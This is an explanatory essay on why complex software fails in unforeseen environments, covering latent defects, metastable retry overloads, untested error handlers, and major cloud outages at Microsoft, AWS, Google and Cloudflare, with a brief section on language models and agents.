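# Why complex software fails in unpredictable environments, and the limits of debugging

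## Faults, failures and the surroundings software runs in

A software failure occurs when a program does not do what it should. Complex software has many parts that depend on one another and on outside systems, and it often works for months before it fails. It tends to fail when something around it behaves in a way its builders did not foresee or test. Engineers look for the mistakes behind such failures by testing and debugging, and for some programs they prove mathematically that the program behaves as intended. Computer scientists have long studied the limits of these methods, and the question now also applies to software that learns from data, such as the language models behind chatbots.

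Much of the vocabulary comes from dependability research, the branch of engineering that studies when people can justifiably trust a computer system. A small invented example will introduce the terms.

### A program that charges twice

Suppose an online shop has a payment program. When a customer places an order, the shop's website sends the program a message with the order number, the card details and the amount. The program adds the charge to a list and sends back a confirmation, and at midnight it sends the list to the card company. Its programmer tested it with a few hundred orders, and every customer paid once.

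One evening the network loses a confirmation. The website has received nothing, so it sends the message again after ten seconds. The payment program processes both messages the same way, and by the next morning the customer has paid twice.

The mistake is that the program never checks whether it has already charged this order. Engineers call such a mistake a *fault*, and programmers usually call it a bug or a defect. This one was there from the first day, but until that evening it was a *latent defect*, a fault that is present in running software but has not yet caused a failure. The *failure* is the double charge, and the repeated message was the *trigger*, the event or condition that turns a latent defect into a failure. The program's *environment* is everything outside it that affects it: the website, the network, the card company, the customers, and the server and whatever else runs there.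 The programmer relied on each message arriving only once. That is an *environmental assumption*, something the programmer relies on being true of the environment, and like most such assumptions it was never written down.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, calls a latent defect a dormant fault. Once active, the fault produces an error, which is a wrong value somewhere in the system's internal state. The error becomes a failure only if it reaches the people or systems that the program serves. In the shop, the error is the second entry on the list. If someone compared the list with the day's orders at eleven o'clock and struck out the extra entry, no customer would notice.

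Uncaught errors spread from one system to another. In the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, the failure of one system becomes an external fault in the next. In November 2026, some customers of First National Bank in South Africa found duplicate charges on their virtual cards. Moyo (2026) reported in *FNB reverses duplicate card transactions* that the duplicates came in a settlement file from another bank, an acquirer, which handles card payments for merchants. Nothing in First National's statement points to a mistake in its own software. Double charges are common enough that the card network Visa has a dispute category for them. Its *Duplicate Processing, Condition 12.6.1* lists a merchant sending the same batch of transactions twice among the common causes.

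The website in the example behaved reasonably. Leach's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, written for the payments company Stripe, describes how a network request can fail. The connection may break at the start, while the receiver is still working, or after the work is complete but before the reply arrives. When a connection breaks partway, the sender often cannot tell whether the work went through. Giving up may lose the shop a sale, but retrying may charge the customer twice. To make retries safe, the sender attaches a unique identifier to each operation and reuses it on every retry. A receiver that has already completed the operation then returns the saved result instead of making a new charge.

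### Correct in one place and wrong in another

Whether the payment program is correct depends on its *specification*, a statement of what the program should do, which people use to judge its behaviour. If the shop's specification is "make one charge for every message", the program was correct even on the evening it charged the customer twice. If the specification is "charge every order once", the program has been faulty all along.

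Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, explains how this can happen. What people want from software, the requirement, concerns the world outside the computer: orders, customers, money. A specification in Jackson's sense covers only the boundary, where messages come in and charges go out. To get from one to the other, an engineer has to add statements about how the environment behaves. Jackson writes the relation as

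E, S ⊢ R

where E stands for the statements about the environment, S for the specification and R for the requirement, and the symbol between them means that R follows from E and S by logic alone. For the shop, E is "each order produces one message", S is "each message produces one charge" and R is "each order produces one charge". When the network repeats a message, E is false. S still holds, and R fails.

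Jackson gives the example of a lift. When the rising car is 8.25 inches below a floor, a sensor switches on and the software turns off the motor. The car coasts another 8 inches and stops almost level with the floor. The software doesn't measure this distance. If wear in the machinery let the car coast 12 inches, it would stop nearly four inches too high, even though the program hadn't changed.

Real message systems include both environments that the payment program might run in. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out queues, which hold messages until a program collects them. Its standard queue keeps copies of each message on several servers. If one of those servers is unavailable when the program deletes a message, the copy there survives and may arrive again, so AWS's *Amazon SQS at-least-once delivery* advises developers to write programs that can safely handle repeated messages. The company's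 other type of queue does not introduce duplicates, according to AWS's *Exactly-once processing in Amazon SQS*. The shop's program is sound with this second type but has a latent defect with the standard queue. Even the second type protects against a sender's own retries only within five minutes, so a website that tries again after six minutes can still create a duplicate.

A program that suits its environment can also fail when that environment changes. In September 2009 the code-hosting company GitHub moved its service to a new hosting provider, and the staff forgot to switch off the scheduled jobs on the old machines. GitHub's *Double Billing Receipts* describes how the nightly billing job then ran in both places and billed customers twice. The unwritten assumption that only one copy would run had been true until the move. GitHub ran a second job to cancel the duplicates. Two days later,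 GitHub's *Revenge of the double billing* (2009) reported that this job had missed customers whose cards had been declined in an earlier batch and were due to be tried again. The repair also had a latent defect, which this unusual group of customers triggered.

Who or what is at fault in such cases is partly a matter of judgement. Avižienis and colleagues define failure by the system's purpose rather than its written specification, so a program can meet its specification and still fail. They accept that, as a result, people may recognise some failures only afterwards, from the damage, and may disagree about whether these were failures.

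### Why the timing looks random

Software does not wear out as machines do, and the code that fails one day can be identical to the code that worked the day before. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli point out that a software fault is present from the beginning, and in that sense a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. But the environment feeds the program a sequence of inputs that nobody can predict, so failures occur at irregular times and appear random, although the randomness is in the inputs.

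Their model is short. Let p be the probability that any single input makes the program fail. The probability of at least one failure in n inputs is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the network repeats one message in a million and the shop takes one order a second, the payment program has about an 8 percent chance of at least one double charge on its first day and a more than 92 percent chance within 30 days. The formula gives every message the same chance of being repeated, but real networks tend to repeat messages in bursts, when a cable or server is having problems. A payment program might therefore run for months without a double charge and then double-charge hundreds of customers within an hour.

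On 12 May 2021, Fastly, a content delivery company that passes web pages to readers on behalf of other firms, released software with a fault that had no effect for almost four weeks. On 8 June, one customer made a valid change to its settings that happened to trigger the fault, and 85 percent of Fastly's network began returning errors (*The Bug Waited 26 Days*, 2026).

Faults of this sort are to be expected in any large system because each part has some chance of being wrong. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that if each of N parts is correct with probability p, the whole is correct with a probability of roughly p to the power N. A program made of a thousand parts, each 99.9 percent likely to be correct, is therefore only about 37 percent likely to be correct. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most of the faults that remain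 in large, complex software at release depend on intricate combinations of internal state and outside requests, which occur rarely and are very hard to reproduce. Heavy load can bring about these combinations by shifting the timing of events that normally happen in a safe order.

### An environment nobody can list in full

Programmers cannot write down everything the environment might do and check the program against each item, because even a very small component can have too many possible inputs. Dijkstra considered a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers, each made up of 27 binary digits. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, about 18 million billion, and trying them all at the speed of the machine in question would have taken more than 10,000 years. A processor that performs a billion multiplications a second could do it in about seven months. But computers now routinely multiply 64-bit numbers,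 and the same processor would need some 10²² years to try every pair of those.

A program's environment includes more than its inputs. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, uses "stimulus" for anything that can change a system's observable behaviour, including configuration settings, database contents, the state of devices, resource shortages and data from other systems. Suppose just 30 such conditions matter to the payment program and each has two states. For example, the disk is full or has room, the database is slow or fast, and the clocks have or have not just gone back an hour. There are 2³⁰ combinations, slightly more than a billion, and testing them all at one per second would take 34 years. Each additional condition doubles that time. The order of events matters too, and ten messages that arrive close together can come in 3,628,800 different orders.

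These counts start from a known list of conditions. Jackson objects that the list has no end, because any general statement about the physical and social world may have an unlimited number of exceptions and special cases. For example, it is unclear how to apply the shop's rule of one charge per order when a customer cancels an order and places it again, or sends two identical orders within a minute. The customer may have sent the second identical order by mistake or may want two of the same item, and the messages look the same in either case.

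Other companies' software adds conditions that a program's developers could not have listed in advance. Inngest (2026), which runs background tasks for other firms' software, uses feature flags, settings that let a company change how its software behaves without releasing a new version. On 10 July 2026, a disruption at an outside infrastructure provider stopped the flag system from returning live values. A release that went out the same day fell back on default settings across several services, which changed how those services routed traffic and degraded the work that customers relied on.

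### Testing, debugging and proof

Testing means giving a system a stimulus and observing its response. The tester also needs a way to tell whether the response is right, which Barr and colleagues call a *test oracle*. It may be a formal specification, an older version of the program or a person who knows what to expect. The choice of oracle affects which faults a test can find. An oracle that compares each charge with the message that caused it will pass the shop's program even when a message arrives twice, because each charge matches its message. An oracle that compares charges with orders will expose the fault, but only if the tester thinks of sending a message twice. Dijkstra remarked that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent.

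Debugging starts from a failure and works back to the fault that caused it. Butler and Finelli describe the usual cycle, in which developers run a program until it fails, find and repair the cause, and run the program again on new inputs.

A formal proof is a mathematical argument, often checked by computer, that a program meets its specification for every input the stated assumptions allow. It can cover all 2⁵⁴ multiplications at once without trial runs, because it is based on the structure of the mechanism. It does not establish that the assumptions hold. An engineer could prove that the payment program makes exactly one charge per message, but the customer would still pay twice if the program received two messages for the same purchase.

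### Software that developers train

Every rule in the payment program is written in its code, so an engineer who wants to know why it charged a card can read the lines responsible. A *language model*, a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece, gets its behaviour from training instead. Developers write a fairly short program that defines a large network of arithmetic operations with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, so the output is gibberish at first. The training software then feeds the network a passage from an enormous collection of text, has it estimate how probable each possible next word or word fragment is, and compares the estimate with what actually comes next. It adjusts every weight slightly to make the right continuation more probable. After repeating this over trillions of words, developers train the model further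 on examples of good answers and on tasks scored by people or other software.

Engineers don't write a rule for refunds, or for anything else the finished model can do. Its abilities are spread across its weights, so when it makes a mistake, there is usually no line of code an engineer could correct. The software around the model also adds a second source of irregularity to the one Butler and Finelli described. In normal use, it picks each next word partly at random, according to the estimated probabilities, so the same request can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next.

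An *agent* is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model produces an instruction, such as to open a page or run a program. Ordinary software carries out the instruction and adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces the next instruction. Engineers call the full record of the agent's observations, reasoning and actions a *trajectory*. An agent's environment includes every website, file and program it can reach, and its actions change some of them. Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy something from the shop, and the payment page stops responding after the agent has submitted the order. The agent now faces the same problem the website faced when the confirmation went missing. No programmer has specified what the agent does next, and if it submits the order again, the customer may pay twice.

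## Hidden defects, unusual conditions and cascading overload

In the payment program, one fault and one trigger were enough to charge a customer twice. Bigger outages often start from a hidden defect too, but it may do no harm until several ordinary conditions coincide, and the system's own safeguards can then spread the damage. People who study accidents in power stations and hospitals described this pattern long before cloud computing existed.

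### Perrow and Cook on accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling are bound to have serious accidents. Interactive complexity means that the parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that there is little slack between the parts, so trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. By "normal" Perrow meant that such accidents follow from the system's design, not that they are common.

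Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only whether a signal had been sent to close the valve, so the operators thought the valve was shut. Other instrument readings appeared to show too much water in the reactor, so the operators cut back the emergency supply.

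Perrow doubted that more safeguards would solve the problem, because each safeguard is one more part that can interact with the rest. He also saw a conflict in how to run such systems, because their complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, but their tight coupling leaves no time for that and requires fixed responses planned in advance.

Richard Cook, a doctor at the University of Chicago with an interest in patient safety, sets out a related view in *How Complex Systems Fail*. Cook argues that a complex system always contains flaws, but its many layers of defence prevent any single flaw from causing a disaster, so staff regard each one as minor. The mixture of flaws keeps changing as people bring in new technology, reorganise the work and repair old problems. A disaster happens when several flaws combine. He adds that repairs made after an accident usually increase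 the system's complexity and coupling, which creates room for new flaws.

Cook's treatise contains almost no data, and its rule that disasters need several failures is hard to refute. One latent defect and one customer's valid settings change caused the Fastly outage of June 2021. This is a counterexample unless the customer's change counts as a failure, and if such ordinary events count, the rule covers nearly every case.

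Perrow's theory has a similar weakness. It predicts an accident at some point but gives no date or rate, so thirty years without an accident at a power station are not evidence for or against it. Some hazardous organisations also have very good safety records. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied several of them, including American air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. They attributed these records to constant training, having several people watch the same operation, and letting whoever knew most take charge at busy moments, regardless of rank. The political scientist Scott Sagan responded in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) with a history of close calls in the command of American nuclear weapons, none of which had led to an accidental nuclear explosion. Because such accidents are so rare, it is hard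 to tell whether a clean record reflects skill or luck.

Cloud services are easier to learn from than reactors because they fail more often and their operators publish accounts of what happened. Readers can use these accounts to check whether several conditions had to coincide to cause a failure and whether the safeguards helped.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

Users' devices connect to Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, through gateway servers. In July 2026 Microsoft changed the Windows software on these servers to fix an earlier problem. According to the company's preliminary report, which Information Age obtained (*Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*, 2026), the change reached servers worldwide over several weeks and then ran for more than three months without trouble.

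The change contained a latent defect that caused *lock contention*. A lock lets only one task at a time use a piece of shared data, and the others have to wait. Suppose each request needs a thousandth of a second of processor time and holds the lock for a twentieth of that. The lock can then serve at most 20,000 requests a second, however many processor cores the machine has. A machine with 8 cores can process only 8,000 requests a second, so it never comes near the limit. A machine with 32 cores could process 32,000, but the lock limits it to 20,000, so requests queue under heavy load.

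These invented figures show how a test on a small machine can miss the problem. Microsoft's load tests had used older hardware with fewer cores, and the contention was worse on newer machines with more. The test traffic also differed from the real traffic, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Constantin's *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (2026) reported that the contention used up the servers' processor time and memory in production.

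Microsoft runs two separate gateway systems of different designs. At about 01:20 UTC on 12 November, the messaging and meeting service Teams had a problem and switched automatically from one to the other, a routine protective step. The second gateway also carried Exchange Online. Its load rose, the pattern of traffic changed, and isolated servers began to fail in some regions.

Nearly 14 percent of that gateway's capacity was already out of service. The preliminary report attributed this to an unrelated issue from the day before, while the final report, dated 20 November, attributes it to planned maintenance (Microsoft, 2026). With 14 of every 100 servers missing, each of the remaining 86 carries about 16 percent more load than usual. Traffic then peaked during the American working day. At 16:20 UTC, Microsoft's engineers received a high-priority alert about Exchange Online.

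When a server stopped responding, the traffic management system sent its users to servers that still worked. This is sensible when one machine has broken, but here every remaining machine had the same defect, and the added load could trigger it. If 24 of every 100 servers fail, the other 76 each carry 32 percent more than their normal load. If 80 fail, the last 20 would each have to carry five times their normal load. In under two hours, more than 80 percent of the gateway servers were unresponsive.

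Traffic measurements from outside Microsoft show that the collapse was sudden. CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe* summarises an analysis of them by Doug Madory of the network company Infoblox. Madory dates the collapse from about 17:35 UTC, more than an hour after the official start time Microsoft gave for the outage, probably because the first failures were too scattered to show in the totals. Fourteen minutes later, half of the 32 worst-affected locations were handling less than half their normal traffic. Within an hour, Exchange traffic was down 84 percent.

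The engineers took three hours from the first alert to establish that there was no general surge in traffic and that the load from missing servers was shifting to the others. They restarted machines, tried to bypass components that seemed to be causing trouble and changed settings on some servers. By 22:00 UTC none of this had worked. Restarted servers stopped responding again as soon as they received traffic.

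Engineers fixed the problem with an update that returned the Windows code to its earlier behaviour. They began to install it at 07:20 UTC the next day and brought servers back in batches, starting with Asia Pacific and then Europe. The incident lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes and was among the biggest in the history of Microsoft 365, according to *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026).

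### Why staged release and regional isolation did not stop it

Microsoft had released the July change in stages. In a *staged release*, a company installs an update on a few machines and watches for problems before extending it to more, so that a bad update affects only a few machines. The method works well for defects that appear quickly under ordinary conditions, but it cannot expose a defect whose trigger does not occur during the release.

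Suppose a failure needs three conditions, and each holds independently in one hour out of twenty. All three coincide in one hour out of 8,000, or about once a year. A release that takes six weeks then has about a 12 percent chance of including such an hour. Real conditions such as maintenance last many hours at a stretch, so they coincide for longer but less often, which lowers the chance further. In November, Microsoft's three conditions were the lost capacity, the Teams traffic and the American peak. According to the final report, even their combination was within normal operating limits and would not have caused a disruption without the defect.

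By then the staged release had also stopped limiting the damage. During the July rollout, an overloaded server with the new code could have passed its users to servers with the old code. By November, no server on that gateway still ran the old code. Spare machines protect a service against failures that affect machines independently, such as broken disks, but much less when they all run the same faulty code.

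Companies can usually undo a bad update by restoring the previous version or turning off the new code with a feature flag. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president whom Constantin quotes, wrote that the company's usual tools could not quickly reverse a change that was several months old. Old changes are generally harder to remove because later updates build on them.

Microsoft also divides its infrastructure into units, with barriers meant to keep a failure in one region from reaching the next, but the barriers failed. The preliminary report attributed this to "a separate issue" without describing it, so it is unclear whether the barriers had a latent defect or the units shared more than their designers believed. Office Watch reports that Exchange Online also cannot switch to another gateway "for scale reasons", although Teams could.

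The outage supports much of what Perrow and Cook wrote. A repair introduced the defect, which was harmless for three months, and the other conditions would have been harmless without it. Cases like this lead Cook to reject the idea of a single root cause. Two safeguards, the Teams failover and the redirection of traffic, made the outage worse. But they presumably also prevent many small failures that never make the news, so a count of outages alone cannot show whether Microsoft would be better off without the safeguards.

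### A race between two programs at Amazon

The AWS outage of October 2025 began in the Northern Virginia region with a defect that depended on timing rather than load. The defect affected DynamoDB, a database service that many customers and other AWS services rely on. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of numerical addresses. A very large number of servers share DynamoDB's traffic, so software keeps its entries in the directory up to date.

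AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes this software. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. The copies run independently in separate groups of data centres so that losing one group does not stop the updates. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. The check relies on the environmental assumption that nothing important will change before the Enactor finishes.

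On the night of 19 October, one Enactor was unusually slow. If its plan is number 100 and the newest plan is number 150 (the numbers are only for illustration), the events ran as follows:

1. The slow Enactor checked plan 100, found it newer than the plan in force and began to apply it. Delays held it up at several addresses.
2. The Planner went on producing plans. Another Enactor picked up plan 150, quickly applied it everywhere and started a clean-up of plans much older than 150.
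3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced plan 150 with plan 100. Its check was by now out of date.
4. The clean-up deleted plan 100 because of its age, although that plan was now in use. All the addresses in DynamoDB's main record disappeared with it.

Engineers call this a *race condition*, a fault in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. If the slow Enactor had been a little faster or much slower, the record might have survived or the software might have corrected it. Instead, the deletion left the system in an inconsistent state that kept every Enactor from applying later plans, so people had to repair the record by hand. The race required at least two Enactors, and AWS ran three for reliability, which is the kind of trade-off Perrow had in mind.

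The record went blank at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers identified it as the problem in 50 minutes and restored all the directory information by 2:25 a.m., but the disruption continued until 2:20 the following afternoon, mostly because other systems had fallen behind.

One AWS system manages the physical machines behind EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. It holds a temporary lease on each machine and has to renew it every few minutes using DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases gradually expired, and a machine without a lease could not take new virtual servers. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to renew all the leases at once. There were so many that the attempts timed out before they could finish, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue, so the system made no progress.

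AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m. its engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting the manager's computers, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28. A backlog of network settings then kept many new virtual servers from connecting properly until 10:36. During that time, automatic health checks on AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic over many servers, alternated between failing and passing, so working equipment was repeatedly taken out of service and put back. Engineers turned off one of the automatic failover mechanisms at 9:36 a.m. to keep that equipment in use.

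### Overload that outlasts its trigger

The lease manager kept failing for three hours after the database recovered. A *metastable failure* is an overload that sustains itself after its trigger has ended. Retries are a common reason the overload continues, and a small model shows how.

Suppose a server can process 1,000 requests a second, in the order they arrive. A client that gets no answer within one second sends its request again, and it gives up after three attempts. It ignores answers that arrive late. The server cannot detect that a client has stopped waiting, so it processes every attempt in its queue.

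Let d be the number of new requests a second. When the server answers in time, each request takes one attempt and the load is d. When more than a second's work is waiting, every answer arrives late, each request uses all three attempts, and the load rises to 3d. The queue then keeps growing if

3d > 1,000

which means a demand of more than about 333 new requests a second.

Suppose a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second normally receives 400, and it stops for two seconds. During the stop, 800 new requests arrive, along with 400 second attempts from clients that have waited longer than a second. The queue now holds 1,200 attempts, or 1.2 seconds of work, and by the time the server reaches each one, the client has stopped waiting for it. With retries, 1,200 attempts now arrive every second, so the queue grows by 200 a second. The server is completely busy, but no client gets a usable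 answer, even long after the two-second stop has ended.

A stop of one second would have done no lasting harm, because the server could have answered all 400 queued requests in time. At 300 requests a second, even a long stop cannot cause a permanent failure. Once the server is running again, the load reaches at most 900 requests a second, so the queue shrinks by at least 100 a second until answers arrive on time and the retries end.

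| New requests a second | Load if answers are on time | Load if every answer is late | After a two-second stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 900 | Recovers |
| 400 | 400 | 1,200 | Stays failed |
| 900 | 900 | 2,700 | Stays failed |

The server fails above 1,000 new requests a second even if no shock occurs. Real systems have less exact thresholds because some answers still arrive in time during an overload and some clients wait longer than others.

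Retries multiply further when services call one another. If a request passes through three services in a row and each tries the next step up to three times, a database at the end can receive 27 attempts for one original request. The unique identifier that makes it safe to retry a payment does not reduce this load.

An operator could avoid the problem by keeping demand below 333, but that would leave two thirds of the server's capacity unused. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) use the example of a cache, a fast store of recent answers, to explain why companies accept the risk. A database that can handle 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if the cache answers nine out of ten. This saves a lot of money, but if the cache empties, the database receives ten times the load it can handle.

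### How common such failures are

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of published incident reports from large cloud providers and smaller companies for signs of metastable failures. These signs were a temporary trigger, something that multiplied the work and kept the service slow after the trigger had gone, and typical remedies such as turning requests away. They found 22 such failures at 11 organisations, 21 of them in public sources. At least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in about a decade were metastable failures.

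Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours, but one at IBM in June 2021 lasted more than three days. Engineers' mistakes and latent defects accounted for about 45 percent of the triggers, and about 35 percent of the incidents involved a surge in load. Forty-five percent of the incidents had more than one trigger. On a strict reading, this only weakly supports Cook's claim that a disaster always needs several failures, although every service also had to be running close enough to its limits for the trigger to matter.

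The study cannot show what share of all software failures are metastable, because companies mainly publish reports on severe outages, the reports vary in detail, and Huang and colleagues had to judge which cases qualified. They marked several cases in their list as only plausible. The four AWS cases are more informative because they come from a known number of major outages at a single company.

The October 2025 outage would probably count as another metastable failure. Its trigger ended at 2:25 a.m., when the directory record was back, but the lease manager stayed in collapse until engineers intervened. The Microsoft case is less clear-cut. CircleID calls it metastable, and the traffic data show the expected loop, with users' devices opening as much as 68 percent more connections than usual while connections carrying responses fell by about 73 percent. The outage also continued through the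 American night, long after the peak traffic that helped to start it. But the locking defect was still in every server, so the defect, rather than the backlog, may have directly caused some of the failures.

### Shedding load and limiting retries

To end a metastable failure, engineers have to break the loop, usually by *load shedding*, which means refusing or dropping some requests so that the server can complete the others in time. Huang and colleagues found that engineers had used load shedding directly in over 55 percent of the cases they studied. Others restarted servers to clear the queues or turned off a feature that was adding work.

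Suppose the server in the retry model has been overloaded for ten minutes, with 400 new requests arriving each second and about 121,000 attempts now waiting. If the operator admits only 200 new requests a second, the load falls to 600 attempts a second and the queue shrinks by 400 a second. After roughly five minutes, answers arrive on time again and the operator can admit every request. Until then, the operator has to reject half of the new requests, so it matters which ones. AWS, for example, held back background jobs on Lambda, its service for running small programs on demand, to give priority to requests whose callers were waiting for a reply.

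Restarting a server empties its queue faster, but this can fail when many servers share the load, because a server that comes back alone may receive the traffic of dozens that are still down. This is probably why Microsoft's early restarts achieved so little and why its engineers later brought servers back in batches.

Retry limits help prevent overload by narrowing the dangerous range of demand. With two attempts per request instead of three, the model recovers from any shock at demands up to 500 requests a second. If clients instead limit their retries to a tenth of their new requests, it recovers at demands up to about 909 a second. Neither limit removes the danger entirely, and both let some requests fail that might have succeeded with another attempt.

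In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026), Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues argue that engineers have concentrated too much on the overload, which they consider a symptom. Huang and colleagues had attributed metastable failures to the behaviour of the whole system rather than to any specific bug. Farahbakhsh and colleagues reply that there is a fault in how the parts fit together.

To make this exact, they give each part a *potential*, a number that is zero when the part is in a good state and that the part's own actions never increase. For a server that can process s requests in each time step and has Q in its queue, the potential is

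max(0, Q − s)

which measures how far behind it is. For the client software, the potential is the number of unanswered requests above some acceptable level. Each part returns to zero if its surroundings cooperate. The server catches up if fewer than s requests arrive in each step, and the client catches up if answers arrive faster than new requests. When an engineer connects the two, each can stop the other from settling. The client's retries lengthen the server's queue, and the server spends its time on old retries whose answers are of no use to the client.

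Farahbakhsh and colleagues call such a loop a *metastable fault*. They prove, within their model, that a metastable failure requires such a loop. An engineer could therefore look for dangerous loops by checking how pairs of components affect each other, without simulating the entire system. A loop may not cause a failure, because the outcome also depends on the order in which the components run.

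Farahbakhsh and colleagues simulated a server that can process 35 requests per step and normally receives 30. The client software resends each unanswered request every four steps, with no limit. The system recovers after a small surge, but after a larger one the backlog keeps growing even when new requests have returned to 30 per step. They note that limiting the number of retries does not eliminate the failure, which agrees with the three-attempt model. They found that it can be eliminated if clients wait longer after each failed attempt, which gives the server time to catch up but makes users wait, or if the server keeps new requests in a separate queue and serves them before retries.

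The separate queue also works in the three-attempt model. At 400 new requests a second, the server answers all 400 on time and has capacity left for 600 old attempts. Clients stop retrying once they receive an answer, so the backlog disappears at any demand below 1,000 new requests a second. The server must be able to tell retries from new requests, and it could do so with the same identifier that protects customers from double charges.

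The evidence for these remedies so far comes from proofs and simulations. A large service has many more loops than a model with one server and one client, and its engineers may not know about all of them. AWS tested its systems at scale before October 2025, yet the lease manager collapsed while it was recovering. The changes AWS announced afterwards included tests for that recovery process and a limit on incoming work based on the length of the queue.

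## Error handling that was never tested

AWS's lease manager collapsed while recovering from the loss of its database, a task it rarely had to perform. Large programs contain a lot of code that runs only when something else has gone wrong. This code gets little use in tests or normal operation, so a mistake in it can stay hidden for years.

In many programming languages, an operation that cannot do its job signals an error called an *exception*. The programmer writes a *handler*, a block of code that runs only if the exception occurs. For example, the connection may fail when the payment program sends its nightly list to the card company. The handler should keep the list and try again later. If it only records "sending failed" in a log, the shop will never collect that day's payments. Tests in which the connection works do not reveal this mistake, because they never run the handler. If the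 connection fails one night in a thousand, the handler has a 69 percent chance of not running at all in its first year.

On 12 June 2025, Google's cloud services failed worldwide because of code that had never run in production. According to the company's incident report, quoted by Willison (2025), Google had released the code region by region, but the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and none occurred during the release. A later policy change of that kind contained blank fields. The database copied it around the world within seconds, and the code, which had no suitable error handling, crashed repeatedly. Google (2025) attributed the change to an invalid automated update and said the outage lasted three hours.

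Software sometimes detects an error and then mishandles it. Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other companies, uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a bot (Cloudflare, 2025). The model reads a file of about 60 features, or traits of a request, and the software allows up to 200. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions added duplicate features to the file and pushed it over the limit. In the newer version of the software, a check returned an error, but the code that received the error did not handle it, so the program halted and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots also turned away real visitors. Engineers ended the main disruption after about three hours by restoring an earlier file.

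### A study of 198 failures

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, University of Toronto, 2014) provides the most detailed evidence on this mechanism. It examined failures in five widely used systems that spread data over many machines and are designed to keep working when individual machines fail. Cassandra and HBase are databases, HDFS is a file system, MapReduce processes large data sets, and Redis keeps data in memory for fast access.

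Yuan and colleagues drew a random sample of 198 severe failures, all from 2010 or later, from the public records of reported problems that these systems' developers keep. They excluded cases where the person who reported the problem was also assigned to fix it, since these probably came from the developers' own tests. Two researchers separately studied each failure's report, logs, source code and repair before agreeing on what had happened, and the team reproduced 73 of the failures.

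In 77 percent of the failures, at least two events had to occur, such as starting a service, losing contact with a machine or changing a setting, and in 88 percent of those the order mattered. In one HDFS failure, a user uploaded data while only one storage machine was running and then added to that data. When a second machine started, HDFS tried to copy the data to it but asked for an outdated version, and the first machine rejected the request. The upload, the addition and the second machine's start were all routine, but together they left the data without a backup copy.

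However, the combinations were usually short. Ninety percent of the failures needed no more than three events, and 98 percent needed no more than three machines, although they had typically occurred on much larger installations. Seventy-four percent happened every time the right events occurred in the right order. Yuan and colleagues judged that a unit test, a small automatic test of part of a program, could reproduce 77 percent of the failures.

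Reproducing a known failure is much easier than finding an unknown one. If a tester can choose from 1,000 different events, there are nearly a billion ordered sequences of three. The developers had already tested these systems heavily, in some cases by deliberately causing random errors, without finding the 198 failures.

### Simple mistakes at the end of the chain

Forty-eight of the failures were catastrophic, meaning all or most users lost normal access to the system. In 92 percent of these, the software had detected an error that need not have been serious and then handled it wrongly. Faulty error handling played a part in only 25 percent of the other failures.

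| Cause of the catastrophic failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Handler ignored the error or only logged it | 25% |
| Handler shut the system down for too broad a class of errors | 8% |
| Handler contained an unfinished-work note such as "TODO" | 2% |
| Handler had another mistake that would show whenever it ran | 23% |
| Handler had a complex mistake | 34% |
| Error handling was not at fault | 8% |

HBase lost data because a handler ignored an error. HBase splits a table when it grows too large, and in this case an unreliable file system interrupted the split after HBase had removed the old table's record. The handler only wrote a log message, so HBase never created the new tables. The developers fixed the handler by making it try again.

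An error handler brought down an entire HDFS installation because the programmer had written it to catch every kind of error. It was supposed to stop a storage machine that had the wrong software version, but when the coordinating machine had a brief problem, every storage machine shut itself down. In MapReduce, a handler that contained little more than "TODO" left jobs hanging on a cluster of 4,000 machines, and a user had to log in to each machine to stop them.

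The complex mistakes were harder to anticipate. In one case, a computer with damaged memory reported that almost all the data it read from HDFS was corrupt. HDFS accepted the reports without checking them and marked good copies as unrecoverable, so nobody could read them. To catch this in a test, a developer would have had to think of a faulty machine that reported good data as corrupt.

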